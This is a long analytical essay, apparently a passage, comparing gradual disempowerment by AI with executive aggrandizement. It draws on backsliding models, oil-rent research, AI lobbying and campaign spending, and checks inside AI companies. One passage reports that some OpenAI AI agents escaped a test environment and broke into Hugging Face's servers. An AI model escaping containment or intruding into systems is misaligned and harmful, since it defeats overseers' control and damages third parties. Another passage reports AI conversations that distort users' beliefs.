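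Since about 1980, money that does not come from citizens seems to have helped some autocracies survive, though researchers still dispute how many. The record gives much less reason to expect such money to make an established democracy decay. Ross himself observed that large oil discoveries had no discernible antidemocratic effect in Norway, Britain or the United States.

If Andersen and Ross's explanation is right, AI's effect would depend on who receives the money. AI profits that stay with companies would not free a government from depending on its taxpayers. But oil revenue replaces only taxes, so AI that also replaced officials and soldiers could have a larger effect than oil has had, though evidence from oil states cannot confirm this.

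### When the rules stay the same

Political scientists use the term "drift" when an institution's effects change while its rules stay the same. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), Jacob Hacker used it to describe how American social programmes came to protect people less well, even though their opponents had largely failed to dismantle them. Jobs and families had become less secure, and the programmes had not kept up. James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change* (2010), distinguish drift from displacement, in which new rules replace old ones.

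Old Sarum, in England, is an extreme case of drift. In 1831 it still elected two members of parliament under a centuries-old right, although its inhabitants had moved away and almost nobody lived there.

Aggrandizers interfere with institutions directly. They mostly change rules, as Turkey's government did with Law 6524 and the 2017 referendum, but they also put existing rules to new uses, as in the reshuffle of the High Council's chambers. The loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen to a court or parliament that nobody has interfered with, because the economy and the state around it have changed.

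Mahoney and Thelen expect drift where an institution's defenders are strong enough to block changes to its rules. A constitution that is hard to amend is a good defence against an aggrandizer, but it does nothing to stop drift and can hinder the reforms needed to correct it.

Drift could also escape the usual measures of democracy. Ross's scores come from the Polity dataset, which rates how a country chooses its chief executive, what constrains that person and how openly people compete for power. A country with fair elections and independent courts would probably get full marks on Polity even if its treasury depended on AI profits and its ministers signed whatever the software drafted. V-Dem, a newer index, uses experts' assessments of practice as well as law, including whether the government complies with court rulings, but this government would comply. Freedom House does ask whether elected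 leaders determine policy, and its assessors might detect some of the change, provided they looked into where the ministers' decisions came from.

The oil studies have the same limitation. Norway's steady score shows that its elections and courts held up, but it is weak evidence of how much leverage Norwegian taxpayers have. This limitation isn't evidence for the argument about AI, though. If no existing index detects a loss of influence, proponents of the argument need to find another way to observe it.

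### Measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest what researchers might record:

| Area | Proposed measures |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labour and capital; the share of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes; the scale of unsupervised AI spending |
| Culture | The share of widely consumed content that people mainly create; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are |
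| Politics | The complexity of legislation; AI's role in legal processes, policy and security; how well democratic mechanisms still influence outcomes |

The measures that look easiest to collect are weak evidence on their own, because human lobbyists can complicate a statute without AI, and a minister may ask for AI advice and then ignore it. The last political measure comes closest to detecting drift because it tracks whether outcomes still respond to what voters want. It is also among the hardest to construct, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that many of these systems have no external reference point.

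Any single score also requires choosing whose influence to count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a scale from 0, no meaningful human agency, to 1, strong human influence, but notes that the scale doesn't specify how people share that influence. The score might therefore stay high under a dictator with obedient AI systems. A measure designed to detect gradual disempowerment could miss executive aggrandizement, just as an index of formal institutions could miss drift.

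*Memetic Capture* (2026) offers a more detailed proposal for culture, the Cultural Human Influence Index. It is a weighted average of four parts:

index = w₁ × production + w₂ × selection + w₃ × participation + w₄ × diversity

Production is the share of widely consumed works made mainly by people, and selection is the share of distribution decisions that people make. Participation measures how much people deal with one another rather than with AI. Diversity compares the variety of AI output with that of the country's human culture. The weights add up to 1, and each jurisdiction sets them by its own priorities.

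An average like this can hide a loss. With equal weights, a fall in production from 0.9 to 0.5 leaves the average unchanged if diversity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, although people would be making far less of their own culture. Countries that chose different weights would also be hard to compare. Publishing the four parts separately would avoid both problems.

Researchers have begun to collect data, starting with individuals. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyse 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's value judgments or lead the user to hand over decisions that depend on personal values. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher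 when people discussed relationships and lifestyle. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this paper and *Gradual Disempowerment*.

In a separate set of conversations that users submitted with feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and a change in who sends feedback could explain it. Users gave the conversations with moderate or severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so customer satisfaction would be a poor warning signal.

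The study is relevant to the cultural measures, but it can't show whether a state still needs its citizens. Its definition of disempowerment also excludes much of what matters for that question. Losing a skill doesn't count if people can still see the world accurately and act on their values, so someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS isn't disempowered. That is sensible for an individual, but when a government department loses skilled staff, that loss may be what removes the check on power.

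Measurement is less advanced for the security forces. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control could decline too subtly for anyone to notice before people have ceded authority. It calls for a formal definition of gradual disempowerment in military systems and suggests that long-term studies might then detect it.

Tax revenue may be the easiest place to start measuring, because governments already publish what they collect from each kind of tax. Kulveit and colleagues do not include the sources of tax revenue among their proposed measures. Ross's tax variable would not be enough because it combines taxes on personal income with taxes on company profits, so a state funded by taxes on AI profits would look much like one funded by taxes on wages. Statisticians would need to separate the two and estimate how much of the profit came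 from AI. A steady fall in the share of revenue that depends on people's work would show that the first of the three losses had begun, though it would not prove that citizens had lost influence.

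## Can people lose control without anyone intending it?

Drift has no aggrandizer, so research on backsliding is hard to apply to it. Grillo and colleagues avoid the common term "democratic erosion" because it suggests a spontaneous process, whereas every theory in their review starts from the choices of goal-oriented actors. This distinction is fairly new. Monika Nalepa, one of the review's four authors, used "erosion" and "backsliding" interchangeably in *Transitional justice and authoritarian backsliding* (2020).

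Being goal-oriented is an easy condition to meet, though. A manager who automates a claims office to save money meets it, and so does a minister who wants better weapons than a neighbouring state has. The scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe is full of such people, but it doesn't require anyone who aims to escape the checks on their power. The models in the review all include someone who has or might have that goal. Grillo and colleagues do recognise unintended damage. They note that populist leaders often attack judges and other elites as an end in itself, with harm to democracy as a side effect, but they use this to explain why populism is a different subject from backsliding.

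### The model without its incumbent

Grillo and colleagues fit the theories they review into one general model with three players: an incumbent, a restrainer (such as a court or an opposition party) and the electorate. Existing institutions let the incumbent set policy anywhere between −z and z. The incumbent proposes a reform, and the restrainer either lets it through or fights it. Fighting lowers the restrainer's payoff by c and defeats the reform with probability q. A reform of size r that gets through can widen the incumbent's range to between −(z + r) and z + r, and can also make the incumbent harder to vote out. The incumbent then announces a policy, and the voters decide whether to back the incumbent. If the incumbent loses office, the old policy stays in place.

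If there were no incumbent and the reforms arrived as by-products of many separate decisions, the restrainer would face nearly the same problem. Fighting would still be worthwhile only if the chance of winning, q, times the harm prevented were greater than the loss from fighting, c. That condition alone gives small steps an advantage. For example, suppose a court wants policy to stay at 0 and suffers a loss of x² when policy is at x. Fighting adds a loss of 0.05, and the court wins half its fights.

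- **One jump from 0 to 0.5.** The harm is 0.25. Half of that is 0.125, which is more than 0.05, so the court fights.
- **Five steps of 0.1.** The first step does harm of 0.01 and the fifth does harm of 0.09. Half of 0.09 is 0.045, still less than 0.05. If the court weighs each step on its own, it lets all five pass and begins to fight only at the sixth.

A court that looked further ahead would fight sooner. But a court's calculation about whether to fight doesn't depend on why the steps happen, so this part of the theory of backsliding still applies when no one is trying to gain power.

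Checks cannot deter a loss of control that no one intends. In these models, much of their effect comes from deterrence, since an incumbent who expects to lose in court or at the next election may never propose the reform. A hundred offices that each buy software do not consider how the court will react, because none of them thinks it is proposing a constitutional reform. The court can still strike down a particular system, but only case by case.

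Voters are worse off than the court. In the model, they can only withdraw their support from the incumbent, which works because the unwanted policy leaves with the incumbent. Voters who dislike the combined effect of a hundred software contracts can remove a minister, but the next minister inherits the contracts.

An unplanned process is less dangerous in one respect. An aggrandizer who knows how large a step would make a court intervene will keep each step just below that threshold. Uncoordinated adopters of AI don't know the threshold exists, so one of them may eventually take a step large enough to provoke resistance.

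### Voters who look for bad intentions

Citizens react to what a reform does, but they also try to work out why somebody proposed it. This is sensible when the danger comes from a closet autocrat, a leader who passes for an ordinary ideologue. *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* (Chiopris, Nalepa and Vanberg, 2025) shows that citizens who firmly oppose authoritarianism can still bring it about by supporting an incumbent whose intentions they are unsure of.

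The version of the model that Grillo and colleagues summarise is simple enough to solve by hand. Voters want a policy b, somewhere between 0 and 1. The incumbent proposes a reform of size r, which also sets the furthest policy the incumbent can choose. Both types of incumbent want policy as close to 1 as possible, so the policy will be r. An ideologue stops there. A closet autocrat, whom voters expect with probability a, also uses the new powers for other purposes, which costs voters a further r². If voters reject the incumbent, they get a challenger who leaves policy at 0, and their loss is b². They therefore keep the incumbent as long as

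(r − b)² + a·r² ≤ b²

Multiplying out the bracket and cancelling b² leaves (1 + a)·r² ≤ 2br, or

r ≤ 2b / (1 + a)

Voters accept bigger reforms when they want more change (a higher b) and when they think an autocrat is less likely. (Grillo and colleagues write at one point that the limit on the reforms voters accept falls as b rises, but their explanation in the next sentence agrees with the algebra here.) For voters with b = 0.4, the limits are as follows.

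| Probability that the incumbent is a closet autocrat | Largest reform voters accept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.40 |

Trusting voters accept a reform twice as large as the change they wanted, because the only alternative on offer is no change at all.

Suppose next that a reform of size r does voters r² of extra harm, whoever carries it out. This goes beyond the model and is only an illustration, but it is roughly what Kulveit and colleagues fear from well-meant automation. Voters should then accept reforms only up to 0.4, the same limit as for an incumbent they know to be an autocrat. But voters who correctly see that the incumbent is sincere will accept reforms up to 0.8. At that size they lose 0.4² + 0.8² = 0.80, five times the 0.16 they would have lost by refusing. More suspicious voters, who put the chance of an autocrat at 0.6, stop at 0.5 and lose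 0.26. So voters who screen for bad intent are least guarded when there is none, and judging the incumbent's motives accurately makes them worse off.

They could avoid the mistake by asking what the reform would do regardless of who controlled it. This is harder than it sounds because the harm may come from many reforms combined, even if none looks dangerous on its own.

Poland's experience suggests that people do reason about motives in this way. After taking office in 2015, the Law and Justice party replaced judges and said it was finishing the removal of communists from public life. Nalepa explains that this was believable because Poland had barely vetted its judges after 1989. The Constitutional Tribunal had struck down the laws that would have required vetting. When protesters interrupted President Andrzej Duda in 2018 with chants of "Constitution", he answered that people felt threatened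 by Supreme Court judges who had sentenced members of the opposition under martial law. A sincere anti-communist could have given that answer, and so could someone hiding autocratic aims. Nalepa argues that many of the party's voters cared about the rule of law and took the reform at face value.

*Democratic Backsliding in Poland in Light of Rule of Law Accountability* (Chiopris and Nalepa, 2024) reports an experiment conducted around the 2019 Polish elections. Uncertainty about an incumbent's motives mattered most among people with less experience of democracy. They were more likely to re-elect an incumbent who was making sweeping changes when they were unsure what the incumbent intended.

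Mazepus (2026), in *Are Citizens Vigilant of Changing the Balance of Power?*, measured suspicion directly. In late 2021, 1,040 Poles each read about four proposals from an imagined government: to change how judges are appointed, to abolish the presidential term limit, to make protests harder to register, and to move the deadline for tax returns. Mazepus randomly varied whether the government came from a party the respondent supported, a party they opposed or an unnamed one. Respondents rated how likely it was that the government had malicious aims, on a scale from 1 to 7. The protest rules scored 5.06 and the tax deadline 3.18. Across all four proposals, people were about half a point more suspicious of a party they opposed than of their own. What a proposal changed could therefore affect suspicion much more than which party proposed it.

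People in the study noticed when a proposal touched a check on power, which is reassuring about aggrandizers. It is less reassuring about AI, because a contract for claims software looks much more like a new tax deadline than a new rule on protests. But the tax deadline was harmless, so people were right to relax about it. The study didn't include a dull administrative change with serious consequences, so it didn't test whether vigilance fails when harm is unintended.

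Citizens judge the motives of critics too. The University of Chicago's *When oversight is contested, citizens are less likely to hold incumbents accountable* describes a model in which people may ignore a warning because they doubt the intentions of the oversight body that issues it. Critics of automation face the same doubt. A caseworkers' union that warns about the loss of human judgment in a benefits office also has jobs to protect, though its warning may still be correct.

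### Decline by collusion

Some accounts of democratic decline don't involve a single aggrandizer. In *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*, Riedl, McCoy and colleagues compare 15 countries and find three routes by which executives concentrate power. They add a fourth, "elite collusion", in which leaders of different parties or factions divide the important offices among themselves and share the spoils. Citizens lose influence without any one person necessarily gaining it.

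Guatemala is the clearest example. A loose coalition of politicians and other powerful people weakened its democracy, largely to protect themselves from prosecution for corruption, and power remained dispersed among them. Elections are a weak remedy under this arrangement because a leader who loses office can return by joining the next president's coalition, so the same people may keep governing through several changes of government.

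Riedl and colleagues say that elite collusion is not necessarily an intentional route to executive aggrandizement. Colluding elites do intend to share power and escape scrutiny, but they may not intend the strongman who sometimes follows. In Nicaragua, collusion helped Daniel Ortega win the presidency in 2006 with 38 per cent of the vote. He then subordinated the courts, the legislature and the electoral authorities to himself. Indonesia's coalition partners also let presidents accumulate power, but they defended the two-term limit when Joko Widodo tried to stay longer, because a president who never left would have been bad for them too.

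So a country can lose democratic control to a group and end up with an autocrat whom few in the group wanted. This is only partly like gradual disempowerment. Colluding politicians know each other, strike bargains and have something to hide, so opponents can expose them. Bernardo Arévalo won Guatemala's presidency in 2023 as a little-known campaigner against corruption, after the ruling groups had banned the main opposition parties and then competed among themselves. The hospitals, banks and ministries that adopt AI have made no such bargain for a campaigner to denounce. Riedl and colleagues also agree with Grillo and colleagues that backsliding results from political agency and that structural conditions do not determine it in advance.

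Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, distinguishes executive aggrandizement, which is by definition attempted by an elected leader, from the capture of a state by alliances of politicians and business. Laebens identifies aggrandizement by its effects. A government qualifies if its measures weaken both the other branches' control over the executive and the voters' control over the government. Laebens argues that weakening both probably reveals a desire to undermine the system. That inference is reasonable for new laws on courts and elections. It would be unsafe for AI, because people with no such desire could produce both effects by buying cheap software for the courts, the audit office and the newsrooms.

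### Post-democracy

The sociologist Colin Crouch came closer to describing drift in *Post-Democracy* (2004). In a post-democracy, elections still take place and can still remove a government. But competing teams of professionals manage the campaigns and pick the issues, most citizens are passive, and governments settle policy in private with elites who mainly represent business. Crouch thought that Western countries were moving towards this condition but did not claim that they had reached it.

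In Crouch's account, workers lost political influence without anyone having to abolish an institution. The industrial working class shrank, and with it the unions and mass parties that had made governments take its interests seriously. Meanwhile, large firms became better able to move their investment abroad, so governments worked harder to please them. The account is therefore partly about dependence, since politicians listened less to organised workers once they no longer needed them.

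Post-democracy looks much like the milder form of disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which elections and prosperity remain but influence has moved elsewhere. It also shows that the idea doesn't depend on AI. It is weaker evidence that such a decline can be unintended, because business lobbyists in Crouch's account know what they want and often get it. Crouch also measures the decline from a high point in the middle of the twentieth century, when many black Americans could not vote and Swiss women could not vote in national elections. Both groups have gained political influence since then.

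### Can a structure dominate people?

Philosophers in the republican tradition (unrelated to the American party) have argued over a more basic version of the problem, which is whether people can be dominated without anyone dominating them. They hold that people are free when nobody dominates them. They define domination as exposure to a power one can't control, even if its holder never uses it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree.

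Philip Pettit, whose *Republicanism* (1997) did much to revive republican political thought, says that only an agent can dominate people. A company or a state counts as an agent because it can act, but a system or a network does not.

William Clare Roberts defends the opposite view in *Marx's Inferno* (2017), a study of Karl Marx's *Capital*. On Roberts's reading, the market itself dominates the people who depend on it, including employers. A factory owner may want to shorten the working day, but prices reflect the decisions of countless people the owner doesn't control, and ignoring those prices means going out of business. Alex Gourevitch makes a related point in *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (2015). Workers without property can leave any particular employer but still have to work for someone, so the way a society distributes property can make them unfree before anyone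 gives them an order.

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), Frank Lovett sides with Pettit. He argues that social structures can put some people at the mercy of others, but that those others are still the ones who dominate. On this view, saying that the structure dominates confuses domination with the conditions that make it possible.

None of these books is about AI, but their dispute applies to it. If competition led every firm and ministry to hand its decisions to software, Roberts could call the result domination even if nobody ended up in charge. Lovett would ask who now has power over whom. It might be the software's owners, the state, or the AI systems themselves if they count as agents who hold that power. If nobody held it, people would have lost control much as a town loses its harbour when the river silts up. That would be a serious loss, but republicans like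 Lovett would not call it domination.

Lovett's question is more useful to an investigator because it leads to a search for whoever benefits. If that search fails, Roberts's example of the factory owner is a better guide to what happens.

### The pressure to compete

Kulveit and colleagues expect people to hand over control that they would rather keep, mainly because firms and states that keep people in charge lose out to competitors that do not. If AI does more and more kinds of work better or more cheaply than people, organisations that removed people will in time make up most of the economy and the state, whatever their founders or citizens wanted.

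Two other pressures speed this up. Employers must pay social contributions and meet minimum wage and safety rules when they hire people, but they face few equivalent costs when they use software. And once firms and prospective workers expect a machine to take over a job, firms stop training people for it and workers stop preparing for it, so human skills can decline before the machine can do the job well.

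Human oversight can become less common in an industry without any firm changing its mind about it. Suppose that firms without human oversight produce 10 per cent of an industry's output, and that their output grows 10 per cent a year relative to everyone else's. They will produce about half of the total after 23 years and nine-tenths after 46, even if every other firm keeps its human supervisors. With an advantage of only 2 per cent a year, they would need about 111 years to reach half, which would leave people a great deal of time to notice and legislate.

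Kulveit and colleagues cite two earlier papers in support. Allan Dafoe (2015) argues that economic and military competition constrains what happens on a large scale, even when everyone is temporarily free to make uncompetitive choices. Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe (2024) apply similar reasoning to the internal structure of states, arguing that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

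One objection is that every step is still someone's choice. A board votes to dismiss the human reviewers, a minister signs the contract, and a parliament decides not to forbid it. Talk of pressure can become an excuse for all of them. Dafoe's distinction partly answers this objection. The board is free to refuse, and its members are responsible for what they decide, but if a rival then takes their customers, the refusal has changed who automates and not how much automation there is. People can therefore be responsible for their own decisions even though none of them decided on the outcome.

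This answer doesn't cover the parliament, which can restrict all the competing firms at once. Competition forces a firm to do something only if its rivals are free to do it. Airlines would save money by flying large passenger jets with one pilot, but they don't because aviation regulators require two. A legislature could similarly require human reviewers, and it could remove the tax advantage of software over staff. Such rules bind only firms in its jurisdiction, so a country that adopts them may still lose business to one that does not. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that limits on AI will need international coordination and will otherwise only delay the loss of control.

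Rivals can sometimes hold each other back without a common authority. Grillo and colleagues describe a model by Gretchen Helmke and colleagues (2022) in which two parties alternate in office and either could rig the electoral map. Each refrains as long as the other does, but once one cheats, both cheat from then on. This restraint lasts only if both parties could gain about the same amount by cheating and neither could gain very much. Two evenly matched states that could inspect each other's armed forces might meet those conditions. Hundreds of firms almost certainly would not if they can't see how much of a competitor's work a person still checks. A state with a long lead in AI would have less to fear from retaliation.

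The argument from competition is also weaker for much of the state than for the economy, because tax offices and benefits agencies, unlike armies, have no rivals. No competing agency would have displaced CMS if it had not changed Medicare's approval rules, and American officials launched the WISeR pilot because they hoped to cut waste. Kulveit and colleagues list other reasons for governments to automate, including lower costs, faster administration and more obedient officials. A government that automates to get more obedient officials has an aggrandizer's motive. One that automates to save money may not, but it could stop and lose only the savings.

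## Do AI developers and automating firms act as aggrandizers?

Private companies build the leading AI systems and make up most of the organisations that adopt them, so two groups of companies might act as aggrandizers. The first is frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The second is the far larger number of ordinary firms that use AI for work they used to pay people to do.

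The definition of an aggrandizer suggests four tests.

1. **Intent.** Does the actor seek power over others as an aim, or does it only gain power as a by-product?
2. **Checks.** Does it weaken the rules and bodies that constrain it?
3. **Cumulative gain.** Does each gain help it win the next?
4. **Mandate.** Does it claim that the public asked for the change?

By 2017 Turkey's government had met all four tests. The tests on intent and checks matter most here because the other two are easy to meet. Many harmless businesses grow by building on earlier success, and nearly every politician claims a mandate. Bermeo thinks many aggrandizers act defensively, so a company could meet the intent test by wanting fewer people to be able to stop it, even if it had no wish to rule anyone.

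### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million lobbying the US federal government between July and September 2026, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). That was 61 per cent more than in the same months of 2025. Meta spent $5.9 million over the same period, the most of any big technology firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

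These totals suggest that the companies want influence, but don't show what they want it for. POGO notes that some of the companies favour more oversight. Anthropic, which publicly supports regulation, nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026. OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million, according to digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, which cites the Financial Times.

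Campaign money is more informative because it goes to particular candidates. AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the November 2026 midterm elections, by the count in Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Much of the spending went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, describes three camps:

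| Groups | Main funders | Aim | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Light regulation, with one federal law that overrides state laws | Lost all three competitive races it entered |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million, to an associated nonprofit); Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and some of its researchers | Binding rules for the most advanced AI | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
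| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | Every candidate they targeted lost |

Anthropic stipulated that the nonprofit could not use its money on elections, as Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports.

Of the $72.3 million that AI-focused super PACs had spent by 6 November, Gage attributes $27.9 million to the camp that wants light regulation and $44.4 million to the two that want stronger rules. The election records do not support what Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO in October: "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The Campaign Legal Center argues that a very small group of wealthy donors is drowning out everyone else on how to govern AI, an objection that applies to both sides. A donor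 who pays for stricter rules still gains influence that other citizens lack, although using it to support a check is hardly what an aggrandizer does.

The networks' most expensive race was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, where Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act on advanced AI, was a candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so even if the spending decided the race, it did not defeat Bores's policy.

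After the primaries, the industry became much more cautious. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent the largest amount, $4.8 million, supporting Darline Graham, a Republican in South Carolina's Senate race, who lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews. Money may not explain these results, since, as Gage warns, most of the defeated candidates were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats.

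The cumulative-gain test depends more on how a campaign affects future influence than on any one race. Super PACs like Leading the Future work partly through fear. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that cryptocurrency groups back candidates who were going to win anyway and then advertise their high success rate, which makes legislators wary of crossing them. But Leading the Future started with around $100 million in August 2025 and finished with just over $20 million and a poor record, so its first campaign has probably made its next one harder.

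The network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules. If it did, the network evaded a check that lets voters see who pays for campaigns.

### No claim to a mandate

Erdoğan and Chávez could claim a mandate from referendums they had won. AI companies have no similar mandate, and their campaign groups have mostly not sought one. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reports on more than 300 online video ad campaigns. Leading the Future's Democratic arm promoted Ben McAdams in Utah as having "fought back against MAGA", while another ad promoted the Republican Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Winning on either message does not give a candidate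 a mandate on AI.

AI developers fail the mandate test. They claim to serve the public, but they do not claim that the public voted for their project. OpenAI's stated mission, for example, is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity, which is a promise about results. When voters were asked directly about data centres, they went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Developers therefore lack one of an aggrandizer's best defences, because citizens who oppose them do not have to argue against the outcome of an election.

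### Overriding state laws

The AI industry comes closest to attacking checks on its power when it pushes for a federal law to pre-empt, or override, state AI laws. Congress has passed little AI regulation, so states such as New York and California have acted first. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, says the industry's groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

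Supporters of pre-empting state AI laws have asked for less over time. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year block on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 proposed a three-year block (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), which covered state laws on AI development (GovTech, *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years*, 2026). In July two House Republicans and a Democrat, among others, proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with requirements that vary by the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

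Whether pre-emption weakens a check depends on what replaces the state laws. If the federal government blocks those laws and puts nothing in their place, it removes fifty potential regulators and leaves only itself, and it has so far been slow to act. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September 2026 that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. A federal law with compulsory audits could constrain developers more than most state laws do. It would also spare them fifty sets of rules, which companies can reasonably want.

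The donors to Leading the Future meet the checks test because they have paid to remove constraints on an industry in which they have large stakes, though they have not yet succeeded. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects the new Congress to pass a stronger bill than the FRONTIER Act, with narrower pre-emption.

### Checks inside the companies

Some of the checks on developers are internal. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its nonprofit board kept control after it took on investors. On 17 November 2023 that board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave, and within five days Altman was back and most of the directors had gone. The board had acted within its rules, but its decision did not hold because the company could not operate without its staff, who wanted Altman. If AI takes over most of the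 research, a future chief executive may not need the staff's support to survive a dispute, and the staff will find it harder to restrain a chief executive they distrust.

OpenAI completed a restructuring in October 2025 (*Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). It turned the business into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit, and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit kept its formal check on the business, the power to appoint and remove directors. But investors now gain more from the company's growth, so they have more reason to resist anyone who slows it.

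The dismissal of three safety researchers a year later is harder to interpret. On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had parted with the three, later identified as Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI accused them of having "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that on 9 October the company called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out.

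The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had brought METR in after some of its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced AI monitorable, and the researchers' letter says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

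Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what the researchers shared. A company can have ordinary reasons to enforce confidentiality, but the same dismissals would also suit one that wanted less scrutiny. Turkey's government also had an explanation for moving prosecutors in 2014. Whatever the motive, dismissals can weaken an internal check. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly about safety. If their colleagues now keep quiet, the company is less able to notice its own mistakes.

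Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since given outside evaluators access. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR staff would have access much like an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

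These agreements with outside evaluators count against the label, because aggrandizers rarely invite inspection. This is especially true of OpenAI's agreement with METR, which OpenAI signed even though METR had published a detailed report on the Hugging Face incident in August. But the agreements are weak checks by constitutional standards. The evaluators depend on the companies they examine for access, while a bank examiner has a regulator's legal powers. METR also has nothing like the Turkish Constitutional Court's power to strike down a law. It can only publish its report and hope that somebody with authority reads it.

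### AI that speeds up AI research

Developers come closest to passing the cumulative-gain test inside their own labs. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) argues that companies will first use their most advanced systems internally, including to do AI research. The company with the best system could then improve it fastest, which the paper calls a "winner takes all" dynamic. It warns that a company could accumulate economic and political power this way before anyone outside noticed. (Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, is a co-author.)

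There is some evidence of the feedback loop. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the pace of AI improvement at Anthropic doubled within a year, largely because AI sped up the company's own development.

A faster pace does not by itself lengthen anyone's lead, though it can make a lead more valuable. If two companies follow the same path six months apart, they stay six months apart when the pace increases.

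| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 2 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |

In every row the follower is still six months behind. The gap in time would grow only if the leader's systems helped it more than its rivals, for example because it kept its best models to itself. Stix and colleagues think companies may increasingly do this. We can't tell from an estimate of Anthropic's pace alone whether it is pulling ahead of other companies, because they may be speeding up too.

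Stix and colleagues also acknowledge that outsiders know very little about how companies use their systems internally. This is a good reason for inspection, but it means their account of power accumulating in secret remains hypothetical. A technical lead does not automatically give a company power over other people either. The 2026 midterms suggest that money from AI can be hard to turn into political victories.

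### Developers who ask for limits

In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter published on 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately pacing" automated AI development. Employees do not set company policy, and an aggrandizer's own officials sometimes object to the aggrandizer's actions, but many of the people doing this work wanted a government to be able to slow it.

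Some of their employers then asked for limits as well. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed principles for legislation on frontier developers. The main measures are:

- compulsory risk assessments and testing by outsiders;
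- evaluators who work inside the companies;
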